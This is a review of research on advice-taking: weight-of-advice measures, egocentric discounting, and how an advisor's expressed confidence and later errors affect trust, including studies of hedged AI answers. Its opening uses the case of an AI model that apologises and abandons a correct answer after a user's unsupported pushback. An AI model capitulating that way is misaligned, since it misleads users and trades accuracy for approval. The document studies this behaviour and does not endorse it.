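# Advisor consistency and expressed confidence: how people weigh advice that holds firm or changes

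## How advice-taking is measured

Research on advice-taking examines how people use someone else's opinion when making their own judgments. The person receiving the advice, the advisee, often cannot check it. A patient lacks the doctor's training, for example, and a traveller asking for directions does not know the road. Advisees therefore rely on cues. One is expressed confidence, meaning how sure the advisor claims or appears to be. Another is consistency, meaning whether the advisor keeps to the same answer when someone objects or asks again.

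Users of AI assistants are in the same position. Suppose a user asks an assistant a factual question and gets the right answer. The user expresses doubt without offering new evidence, which is called pushback. The assistant apologises and gives a wrong answer instead. Any change to an incompatible answer is a reversal, and a reversal in response to pushback is a capitulation. The user now has to decide which answer to believe and how much to trust the assistant with the next question. These are separate decisions, since a user might keep the first answer but trust the assistant less, or accept the second and trust the assistant more because it seemed open to correction. Psychologists can measure both, but they developed their methods mainly with human advisors, in experiments where nobody pushed back.

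### The judge-advisor system

*Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, the set-up that dominates the field, in which the "judge" is the person receiving advice. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that Sniezek and Buckley wanted to fill a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly studied equals who reach a verdict together, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Advice fits neither, because more than one person contributes but only one decides and is responsible for the result.

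In a trial, the advisee makes a first estimate, receives the advice, and then makes a final estimate. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports a typical version with 30 undergraduates and 15 questions about the dates of historical events. In its sample trial, the advisee first answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, "advisor K" says 1830, and the advisee sees both dates before typing a final answer. A computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 estimates that other students had given earlier. Participants earned a small bonus for every final estimate of better than average accuracy, so they had a reason to take the advice seriously. They never learned during the experiment whether they or their advisors had been right.

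### Weight of advice

Because the answers are numbers, a researcher can work out how far the advice moved the advisee. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an advisee first estimates 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 120. The advice was 60 above the first estimate and the advisee moved 20 toward it, so the weight is 20/60, or 0.33. An advisee who stayed at 100 would score 0, one who moved to 130 would score 0.5, and one who adopted the advisor's estimate would score 1.

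Values outside this range are possible. An advisee who dropped to 90 after hearing the advice would score −0.17. Such cases are rare, perhaps under 5% of the total (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024, *Advice taking when the stakes are high*), and researchers commonly set negative values to zero. This removes the distinction between advisees who moved away from the advice and those who ignored it, which matters if the advisor has just done something to lose the advisee's trust.

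The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Even when it is defined, weight of advice doesn't measure the confidence people gain from agreement. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter by Jaquiery, describes an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which advice close to the advisee's own estimate left the estimate unchanged but made the advisee more confident in it.

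### Egocentric discounting

In Yaniv's experiment the mean weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged less than 0.5. This tendency to favour one's own estimate over an advisor's is called egocentric discounting, and researchers have found it many times since. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and concluded that people in estimation tasks move about a third of the way towards the advice. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a 2023 meta-analysis with a somewhat higher average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 for advisors whom the experimenters presented as poor and 0.48 for those they presented as good.

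This is considered a mistake because if two people are equally good at a task and err independently, the average of their estimates will usually be closer to the truth than either one alone. In the canal example, the midpoint of 1905 and 1830 is 1867.5, and the canal opened in 1869. Yaniv used the true answers to calculate that the best average weight in his experiment would have been 0.44, which was 0.17 higher than the weight participants gave the advice. Even so, using the advice cut their mean error from 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by 0.17 would have improved the final estimates by only another 3 to 6%, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

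Half is the right weight only between equals. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derived the general rule for estimates that are independent and, on average, correct:

best weight of advice = advisee's error variance / (advisee's error variance + advisor's error variance)

Error variance is the average squared distance from the truth. If the advisee's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the best weight for the advice is 0.75, and an advisee who weights both estimates equally is still discounting the advice. If the variances are reversed, the best weight is 0.25, so a low weight is not in itself evidence of stubbornness. Jaquiery points out that many experiments do not give enough detail to establish the best weight, so their results can show only that one condition produced more advice-taking than another.

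Why people discount advice is still in dispute. Yaniv argues that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's reasons for a different one. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had proposed this earlier. In Yaniv's results, participants whose first estimates were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the less accurate half gave it 0.33. This fits his explanation well if knowledgeable people can recall more in support of their answers. A general tendency to think well of oneself does not readily explain the difference. Yaniv argues that a wish to appear consistent does not explain it either, because participants typed their answers in private and never had to justify them.

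An experiment by Trouche and colleagues, which Jaquiery also describes, counts against this account. The experimenters secretly swapped the two numbers, so that participants saw the advice as their own first estimate and their own estimate as the advice. Participants then discounted the number they had actually come up with, even though any reasons they had were reasons for that number. Believing that an opinion is one's own seems to be enough to make people favor it.

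Kämmer and colleagues list several further explanations, and more than one could be true. Many people do not appreciate how much averaging helps. Some may expect to regret changing their minds if the advice turns out badly, or fear that relying on others makes them look incompetent. Also, participants in most of these experiments had not asked for the advice.

Discounting can also be read more charitably, as a sensible default in a world where some advisors mislead. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery told participants that one advisor would always give the best advice possible and that another might sometimes steer them away from the right answer. A computer generated both advisors' estimates in the same way. Even when participants rated the advice as honest, they gave the supposedly reliable advisor's estimates a weight of 0.67 and the other's 0.48. Only 15 people contributed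 to that comparison, though an earlier run of the same design gave the same result. People's beliefs about an advisor's motives can evidently change how much weight they give to advice of the same quality.

Outside the laboratory, discounting may shrink or vanish. Løhre and Halkjelsvik analysed a Norwegian television game show in which contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day, with up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) at stake. At three points of their choosing, contestants could ask for advice from family or friends, celebrities in the studio, or viewers in their home town. Across 147 judgments, the average weight on advice was 0.58, so contestants trusted the advice slightly more than themselves. The high stakes may be one reason, but contestants had also requested the advice, the questions were very hard, and a national audience was watching. The data cannot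 separate these influences.

### What an average weight conceals

An average weight of 0.33 could mean that everyone moves a third of the way towards the advice, or that two people out of three ignore it and the third adopts it completely. Real data contain much of the second pattern. Weights tend to cluster at 0, at 1 and around 0.5, so a mean of 0.39 describes few of the participants. Bednarik and Schultze cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which participants chose one of the two estimates in close to half the cases, took the plain average in about 20%, and blended the estimates unequally in the remaining 30% or so.

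To deal with this, Himmelstein (2022) proposed a statistical model that treats advice-taking as two stages. The advisee first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only an advisee who compromises then decides how far to move. Each of the earlier studies that Himmelstein reanalysed showed the three clusters. In a 2026 conference abstract, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the model to a much larger dataset of over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mixture varied widely between people and between studies. In some studies, participants declined the advice more often than they compromised. These results are consistent with Soll and Larrick's figures, because "compromise" includes every blend of the two estimates, equal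 or not, and such blends made up about half of their cases too.

The distinction affects what an experiment on confidence or consistency can establish. Suppose an advisor's wavering lowers the average weight from 0.4 to 0.3. The drop could occur because more people reject the advice outright, which would mean that wavering disqualifies the advisor for some people and doesn't affect the rest. It could also occur because everyone moves a little less toward the advice, which would mean that people treat wavering as one consideration among several. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* reports a similar case. Chinese participants gave advice more weight on average than German participants because they more often chose to average the two estimates.

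### Switching, ratings, choice of advisor and payment

Many questions have no intermediate answer. An advisee can compromise on the date of a canal but not on whether two medicines are safe to take together. For such questions, researchers count how often the advisee's final choice matches the advice. Treffenstädt notes that this measure is coarse unless each person answers many questions. It also includes cases where the advisee already agreed with the advisor, so it is more informative to count how often advisees switch from a different option to the advisor's. The form of the task seems to affect the result. Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of discounting in choice tasks than in numerical estimation, and in one stock-forecasting task participants relied on advisors more than the advisors' records warranted. Findings about weights may therefore be a poor guide to exchanges in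 which an assistant answers yes or no.

Researchers also ask advisees to rate how competent or trustworthy they consider the advisor, but these credibility ratings are only loosely related to how much people follow the advice. In an experiment by Schultze and colleagues, which Jaquiery reviews, participants moved towards numbers openly labelled as the output of a random number generator about as far as they moved towards advice from people with no particular expertise. Advisees may also adjust out of politeness. Treffenstädt cites Harvey and Fischer's suggestion that they make a token adjustment to avoid offending someone who might be useful later. Kämmer and colleagues describe how advisors who disclosed a conflict of interest sometimes gained influence because advisees worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation.

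Researchers can also let people choose their advisor, which comes closest to the user's second decision, whether to rely on the assistant next time. In *Psychology of advisor choice*, Jaquiery introduced participants to pairs of advisors, such as a more accurate and a less accurate one, and recorded which they picked afterwards. In some conditions, participants got no feedback on who had been right. People's choices can differ from what they say they value. In a study by Hur and colleagues, summarised by Kämmer and colleagues, participants intended to select advisors mainly for competence but then favoured those who had expressed warm feelings towards them.

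Willingness to pay measures the same preference in money, but paying for advice also changes how much weight people give it. Experiments by Gino, which both Kämmer and colleagues and Jaquiery discuss, showed that people sought expensive advice less often than cheap advice but gave it more weight once they had it. They also gave more weight to advice they had paid for than to the same advice when a coin flip had made it free. Someone who pays for an assistant may rely on it more for that reason alone.

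After a reversal, these measures could easily give different results. A user may accept the assistant's new answer, rate the assistant as less competent than before, and still use it again the next day because it is quick and pleasant. Whether a study finds that capitulation "reduces trust" then depends on which of these the researcher recorded.

### Advisors who speak only once

In the standard design, the advisor gives advice once and never learns how the advisee responds. Treffenstädt observes that in many experiments the advice consists of computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier study. Even when researchers recruited live advisors, the advisors wrote down their advice in a separate room and had no further contact with the advisee. As of 2017, Treffenstädt knew of no experiment before his own in which advisors could react to anything the advisee did. His experiments examined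 how advisors respond when someone disregards them, not whether they change their answer. Kämmer and colleagues describe the typical laboratory study as one in which advisor and advisee are anonymous to each other and have no past or future relationship.

Some researchers have loosened these restrictions. Jaquiery reviews experiments by Minson, Liberman and colleagues in which pairs of people made estimates, discussed them and then gave final answers. People discounted their partner's estimates less after discussion, and not at all when the pair had to agree on a joint estimate before answering separately. But each partner was both advisor and advisee, so changing position was an ordinary part of the exchange. It meant much less than it does when an expert, or a machine that presents itself as knowledgeable, abandons an answer because someone disapproved of it.

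The weight of advice becomes ambiguous when the advisor can change position. In the earlier example, the advisee started at 100, heard 160 and finished at 120. If the advisor had retreated to 110 under questioning before the advisee settled on a final figure, the weight would still be 0.33 against the original advice, but it would be 2 against the revised advice, well outside the normal range. Neither number measures whether the advisee thinks better or worse of the advisor for retreating. Evidence about reversals therefore comes mostly from fields other than advice research and from experiments that modify the standard design, for instance by having the advisor answer the same question twice.

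## How an advisor's stated confidence changes the weight of advice

Advisors who speak only once can still show how sure they are. "It opened in 1869" and "1869, I think, but I'm guessing" give the same date for the Suez Canal, but most people would rely more on the first. They would be using the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that a more confident advisor is more likely to be right. The heuristic is sound if advisors can tell what they know from what they don't and have no reason to exaggerate.

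### Why confidence can carry information

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the heuristic in 1995 using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes their model, in which two people need to settle on the same option and both want it to be the best one, but one of them has better information about which that is. Suppose two walkers come to a fork and only one has been there before, long ago. She can't convey everything she half remembers, but she can say "left, I'm sure of it". Thomas and McFadyen assumed that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners find a statement persuasive in proportion to the confidence expressed. They proved that pairs who behave this way reliably reach the best joint decision.

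The proof covers only people whose interests coincide. Pulford and colleagues contrast them with a used-car dealer who promises that a car will last at least five more years. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but would sound just as sure about a bad car, so the customer learns little from the dealer's confidence.

Confidence also matters less when people can give reasons. Someone who has solved a puzzle can often convince others by explaining the solution, even hesitantly. Explaining why two faces look alike is much harder, so the listener has to rely mostly on how sure the speaker seems.

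### A worked example

Suppose a question has two possible answers. An advisee is 60% sure of A and so gives B a 40% chance. The advisor then says B, with 90% confidence. The advisee might take that figure at face value, assuming that answers this advisor gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. If the advisor's evidence is also independent of the advisee's, the advisee can multiply the odds:

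odds on B = (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.90 / 0.10) = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6/7, so the advisee should be about 86% sure of B. If the advisor had claimed only 65% confidence, the odds would be (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.65 / 0.35) = 1.24, and the advisee should be about 55% sure of B.

An ideal advisee would therefore switch to B in either case, so a researcher who counted only switches would see no effect of confidence. But the weight of advice would be 0.91 after the confident advice (moving from 40% to 86% when advised 90%) and 0.61 after the hesitant advice (moving from 40% to 55% when advised 65%). Real advisees usually move less than this. One who moved a third of the way towards the advisor's figure would reach 57% for B after the confident advice but only 48% after the hesitant advice, and so would switch only in the first case.

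The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the advisor's 90% answers are right only 70% of the time, the advisee should be 61% sure of B, not 86%. If the two of them based their opinions on the same newspaper article, part of the advisor's confidence comes from evidence the advisee has already counted, and 86% is again too high.

### Do people infer knowledge from confidence?

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. Wake Forest University's early announcement of the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), adds that the students saw forecasts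 for 24 stocks and that both advisors predicted the same number correctly. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor.

The students judged the extreme advisor to be more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment they also mistakenly thought this advisor had been right about more stocks. If a stock rises, an advisor who gave it a 90% chance and one who gave it a 65% chance have each made one correct prediction. Both impressions were related to which advisor the students preferred, which fits the idea that they took confidence as a sign of knowledge.

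These results concern how people rate and choose advisors. The students were imagining whom they would hire, and had no estimates of their own to revise. There is some evidence that confidence also affects whether people use advice. Pulford and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Van Swol and Sniezek that used a task with demonstrably correct answers. Of five factors, only confidence predicted whether people used the advice.

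In experiments with money at stake, Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowing more makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the other could not see. On the key trials, one student's likeness closely resembled the right photograph and the other's resembled none of them. The pair could talk for up to two minutes before each wrote down a choice. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces. The later experiments used a simpler task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third.

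| Experiment | Pairs | Mean confidence with strong and weak evidence (0–100) | Trials on which the partner with strong or weak evidence prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 28 | 70 and 57 | 61% and 32% |
| Shapes | 41 | 84 and 68 | 86% and 8% |
| Shapes, in person or by text message | 39 | 82 and 71 | 85% and 10% |

On the remaining trials the partners disagreed, and discussion had a large effect on the less informed partner. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with the poor likenesses chose the right face 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, students with those likenesses chose it 60% of the time. Discussion made the better-informed students, who had the good likenesses, slightly less accurate. They were right 66% of the time after discussion, compared with 73% for people working alone with the good likenesses.

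The payments probably account for some of this agreement. A student with no useful evidence earned nothing by holding out, and so had a reason to go along with the partner even without believing the partner was right. Advisees who aren't rewarded for agreeing might well give way less. The experimenters also varied confidence only indirectly, by varying the evidence, so students with good evidence may have persuaded their partners partly because they could describe it better. That explanation works less well for the shapes, where the conversations were very short, one consisting only of "A?", "A" and "Yeah".

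In those brief exchanges, students seem to have conveyed much of their confidence through timing. In the third experiment, students with strong evidence were the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials. Those who suggested answers first more often also prevailed more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Pairs who typed messages from separate rooms did just as well as pairs who met in person, although the experimenters had expected seeing faces and hearing voices to help. Written words are evidently enough to convey confidence, which matters for assistants that communicate mostly in text.

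The pilot data for the shapes also show how badly an advisor's stated confidence could mislead a listener. People with weak evidence chose the correct shape 53% of the time, close to chance, but their confidence averaged about 74 out of 100 on a scale from "not at all sure" to "completely sure". That figure is not strictly a probability, but if the advisee in the worked example read it as a 74% chance that such an advisor was right, the advisee would become about 65% sure of B. Based on the actual accuracy of 53%, the advisee should be only 43% sure of B and stay with A. Confidence still helped these pairs because people with strong evidence were more confident than people with weak evidence, but an advisee who hears from only one advisor cannot make that comparison.

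### When the advisor gains by sounding sure

Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, changed the scoring so that the better-informed player could profit from misleading the other. The task was again to compare shapes, this time with 55 pairs. If both players were right, they earned 30 points each, and if both were wrong, they earned 20 each. If only one was right, that player earned 60 and the other earned 10 or nothing.

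Some players took the opportunity. Those with strong evidence wrote down the right answer on 97% of trials, but their last spoken answer was right on only 91%. They also used a less obvious method, keeping quiet about the right answer at the start of 31% of trials and letting the other player suggest an answer first. Since people who know the answer usually offer it quickly, holding back makes a well-informed player look uninformed. The player who held back went on to collect the full 60 points on 8% of all trials.

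Even so, players with weak evidence wrote down the right answer 74% of the time, far more often than if they had been guessing. A conflict of interest made the confidence heuristic less reliable, but listening to the other player still helped because most of the better-informed players were honest most of the time. People also seem to know to be more careful in such situations. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) cites an experiment by Watson and Morgan in which people took significantly less advice from an advisor who was competing with them than from one who was cooperating.

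Wanting to look competent gives many advisors a less obvious reason to exaggerate their confidence. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) reports four experiments and a survey of professional advisors, and concludes that advisors overstate their confidence to promote themselves even when others penalise them for it. If so, the condition that advisors have no reason to exaggerate will often fail even when advisor and advisee want the same outcome. For example, a financial advisor may want a client to prosper and also want to impress them.

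### Who relies on confidence, and when

A doctoral thesis by Wesson (2005), *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, describes nine experiments that used everyday expressions of confidence instead of numbers. People relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less sure of their own answer, whether because of the type of task, its difficulty or the timing of the advice.

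An unsure person has good reason to be easier to persuade, though this may look like a weakness that confident speakers exploit. By the odds calculation, the same advisor who should bring an advisee from 60% sure of A to 86% sure of B should leave an advisee who began 95% sure of A still 68% sure of A. The danger is that unsure people are also less able to notice when an advisor's confidence is unfounded.

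Wesson also found that more confident speakers seemed more competent, but that people liked them less if they sounded too confident. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking regard moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference between reflective people and others disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Reflective people may reason that anyone who understands an unpredictable situation would not be so sure about it.

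Advisees also use an advisor's confidence to judge how sure they should be. In the odds calculation, agreement from a competent advisor should always make an advisee more confident. If an advisor says A with 55% confidence, an advisee who was 60% sure of A should become about 65% sure. Woo found that when the available evidence was clear but the advisor was uncertain, advisees often became less confident even though the advisor agreed with them. This happened most consistently when advisees had been much more confident than an expert advisor.

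An advisee can reasonably become less confident in an answer when a hesitant advisor agrees with it. If an expert is barely sure of an answer that seemed obvious, the question is probably harder than it looked. The advisee learns that the expert favours A, but also that the evidence for A is weaker than it seemed. The odds calculation leaves this out because it treats the advisee's own 60% as fixed before the advice arrives.

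### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

An advisor can be sure of a judgment about an uncertain event. A forecaster who says there is a 57% chance of rain may be quite certain of that figure. Someone who says "I'm not sure, but I think it'll rain" gives a definite prediction and expresses doubt about it. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the advisor's confidence from the certainty of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants.

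In most of the studies, participants earned money for correctly predicting the results of basketball or baseball games on the day of play. They received advice for each game and learned that each piece came from a different person. The experimenters based the advice on well-calibrated betting markets, so all of it was good. Some advisors simply predicted a winner, and others began with "I am not sure but". The experimenters also varied whether the advice was a flat prediction, a percentage, a range of possible scores or a statement that one team was more likely to win. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) explains that participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

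Participants gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were not sure, as the confidence heuristic would suggest, but generally not to uncertain advice. In the detailed results quoted in the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), participants rated advice that a team had a 57% chance, or "about 57%", of winning more highly than advice that the team would win. They rated advice in the form "I am X% confident that" as highly as a flat prediction. However, they rated "will probably win" below "will win". This may be because a percentage sounds like the result of analysis, whereas "probably" could be a guess.

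Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice when they made their own predictions, so the effect extended beyond ratings. In the last two studies, they chose between an advisor who gave flat predictions and one who gave approximate percentages. Most chose the one who gave percentages, whether that advisor came second (82.4%) or first (83.8%).

This seems to conflict with Price and Stone, whose students preferred the advisor with more extreme estimates, but the two studies made different comparisons. Both of Price and Stone's advisors gave likelihoods, and the students preferred the higher ones. Gaertig and Simmons mainly compared likelihoods with flat statements, and they also found that the preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was larger. People may like advisors who give probabilities, especially high ones.

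Sport suits uncertain advice because everyone knows that the better team can lose. An advisor who says a team will definitely win is claiming to know something nobody can know. Two medicines either interact or they don't, so a pharmacist who puts the chance at 57% reveals a gap in their own knowledge. It isn't clear that people pay much attention to this difference. In five experiments, Woo varied whether an advisor's wording suited the kind of uncertainty involved, and found that advisees took limited notice of whether it did.

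Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested numerical forecasts that came with a confidence interval, a range in which the advisor expects the true value to fall. In all but one study, participants chose to follow this advice at least as often as advice that gave only a single figure. The confidence heuristic therefore seems to apply mainly when advisors express doubt about their own judgment. Advisors who give a realistic range or probability do not usually lose influence, and can gain some.

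### Confidence in the wording of AI answers

AI assistants can hedge in the first person or describe the matter itself as unclear. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a preregistered experiment. In September 2023, 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given that July. Half the answers were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. For another, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but".

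| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered agreement, confidence in the answers and willingness to use the system. The hedges had no detectable effect on how trustworthy participants considered the system. This was the rating closest to credibility, and it was based on questions about qualities such as competence and honesty. With human advisors, Gaertig and Simmons found that "I am not sure but" did lower credibility. The results may differ because their participants rated each piece of advice,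 whereas Kim and colleagues asked for one overall judgment of a system that had hedged half the time. Users might also consider a machine honest for admitting doubt, which could offset any loss of perceived competence.

In the first-person group, participants said they had used the AI's answer in 57% of cases when it hedged and 73% when it did not, and they searched the internet more often after a hedge. One participant described the confidence heuristic almost exactly, writing that if the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". But the experimenters had placed the hedges at random, and the AI's confident answers were wrong as often as its hesitant ones.

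The gain in accuracy also depends on the study's design. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to participants agreeing less often with wrong answers. When half the answers are wrong and the only options are yes and no, even indiscriminate doubt doesn't lower accuracy, because a rejected answer is as likely to be wrong as right. With an assistant that is right nine times in ten, indiscriminate doubt would usually mean rejecting a correct answer, so random hedges could easily make its users less accurate.

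In Kim and colleagues' study, only the first-person group differed significantly in agreement from the group without hedges, but the two hedging groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the results don't show that only first-person hedges affect agreement. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, impersonal hedges had the larger effect. Agreement fell significantly for impersonal hedges, from 85% to 71%, while the drop from 80% to 73% for first-person hedges was not significant. The two wordings differed most clearly in their effect on willingness to use the system, which only first-person hedges reduced.

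Other research on personal wording is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite Oba and Berger, who found that tentative phrases such as "I feel like" persuade people more than impersonal versions such as "it feels like". For expressions of certainty, the impersonal version seems to be more credible, judging by the title of a 2024 paper, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*. This may be because the first person draws attention to the speaker, which could add warmth to a mild opinion but also remind the listener that a claim of certainty is only one person's view.

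In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the confidence and detail of AI answers in a preregistered experiment with 304 participants. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 statements of opinion, before and after reading an AI response. They answered on a slider from 0% to 100% that excluded 50%, so they had to take a side. Low-confidence responses contained hedges, high-confidence ones contained words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither. Detailed responses had more facts, statistics and citations. The AI was always right on the factual claims, but participants did not know this and received no feedback.

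With the slider, the experimenters could separate a change of side from a change in strength of belief. The advisee in the worked example changes sides after both the 90% and the 65% advice, but moves 46 percentage points after the first and 15 after the second. Detailed responses with medium confidence were associated with the largest overall changes, although Wu and colleagues had expected higher confidence to produce more change of every kind. Highly confident responses moved beliefs towards the AI's position but were less effective at making people change sides.

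"Undoubtedly" won over no more opponents than a plain statement did, which suggests that people did not take the AI's confidence at face value. Emphasis may have reassured people who already agreed while making others suspicious. Users may also not need the emphasis, because a plain statement from an AI already sounds confident. Wu and colleagues noticed that their language model left out words like "might" and "possibly" unless asked to include them, so the medium-confidence responses were close to what a user would ordinarily see.

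Participants moved away from the AI's position in 19% of cases, and were more likely to do so when it expressed low confidence. Many of them had misunderstood which side the AI was on. When the experimenters reclassified the answers according to what participants thought the AI had said, the figure fell to 12%. Unclear wording, rather than distrust, therefore explains some of the influence that hedged answers lose. The experiment cannot show how confidence affects an assistant's credibility, because participants reported their beliefs and how much the AI had influenced them but did not rate its competence or honesty after each response.

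## What happens when a confident advisor proves wrong

In many experiments on stated confidence, confident advisors have an advantage because participants never learn whether the advice was right. Confidence becomes a risk when they can find out. According to the calibration hypothesis, people find advisors credible when their confidence matches their accuracy. On this view, confidence helps an advisor until people see that it was misplaced, and then the advisor loses more credibility than a less confident one would have.

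MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued in 2008 that people treat confidence as a valid cue when they have no other information, but stop relying on it alone once they have evidence of how an advisor's confidence relates to accuracy. This view and the confidence heuristic both predict that a confident stranger will be influential. They differ only about confident advisors whose record people can see.

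### What a single error should change

In the earlier example, an advisee who took an advisor's 90% confidence at face value should have become 86% sure of B. An advisee who knows that this advisor's 90% answers are right only 65% of the time should end up about 55% sure of B, just as if a well-calibrated advisor had claimed 65% confidence, so the advisor gains nothing by exaggerating.

Most advisees don't know how closely an advisor's confidence matches their accuracy and have to learn it from the advisor's right and wrong answers. Suppose an advisee thinks it equally likely that answers the advisor gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time or only 65% of the time. The advisee then expects such answers to be right about 78% of the time. An overconfident advisor would get one wrong 35% of the time and a well-calibrated advisor 10% of the time. After one wrong answer, the advisee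 should therefore be 78% sure that the advisor is overconfident (0.35 / 0.45), and the expected accuracy of the next such answer falls to 71%. If the answer had been right, the expected accuracy would have risen only to 80%.

One error by a confident advisor should lower trust more than one success raises it. An error on an answer given with 65% confidence should lower trust less, because a well-calibrated advisor would be wrong on about a third of such answers.

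### Witnesses who were sure and mistaken

The first direct tests used imaginary court cases. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that errors damaged confident witnesses more than witnesses who had admitted doubt about the same testimony. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and in half the versions was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain one more credible when there was. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. Their preference changed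 in the same way when they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, adapted a similar design by MacCoun and colleagues to test whether people punish the error or the lack of good grounds for confidence. Participants read statements from two witnesses who disagreed about which car had caused an accident. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was confident about it. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which statement to believe, first with no further information, then after learning whether the identification was right, and again after learning how good the evidence for it had been.

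In the first experiment, with 108 participants, both witnesses named the wrong man, but he turned out to have an identical twin who was friends with the driver. In the second, with 109 participants, both named the right man, but camera footage showed that neither could have seen his face.

| What participants knew | Credibility of confident witness | Credibility of unconfident witness | Believed the confident witness |
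|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Experiment 2: statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The confident witness's rating fell by 1.71 points after an error that did not lower the unconfident witness's rating. The error was about the identity of the passenger, which had no bearing on which car was at fault, yet it made people much less willing to believe the confident witness's statement as a whole.

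The twin restored most of that credibility, although the confident witness still scored slightly lower than at the start. In the second experiment, the confident witness lost credibility despite being right. People were evidently judging whether the witness's confidence was justified, and they used accuracy as evidence of that until they had better evidence. But they had it only because the experimenters told them what the witnesses had been able to see. Advisees rarely know this much about an advisor's evidence.

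*Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults and children aged 5 and 6 used both confidence and accuracy to judge informants. Only the adults marked down informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Confidence as a commitment

In the calculation above, an error is information about how far to trust the advisor's next answer. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue for a more social explanation, in which confident speakers stake their reputation on a message. This gives listeners a reason to accept it, since someone with weak evidence would be foolish to take the risk. But this works only if listeners penalize the speaker when the message proves unreliable.

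In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person. They were more likely to follow the confident person, but trusted the unconfident one more after the advice proved wrong. Two experiments also examined advisors who were persuasive because of their competence rather than their confidence. Participants followed both kinds of advisor, but lost more trust in the confident ones after bad advice.

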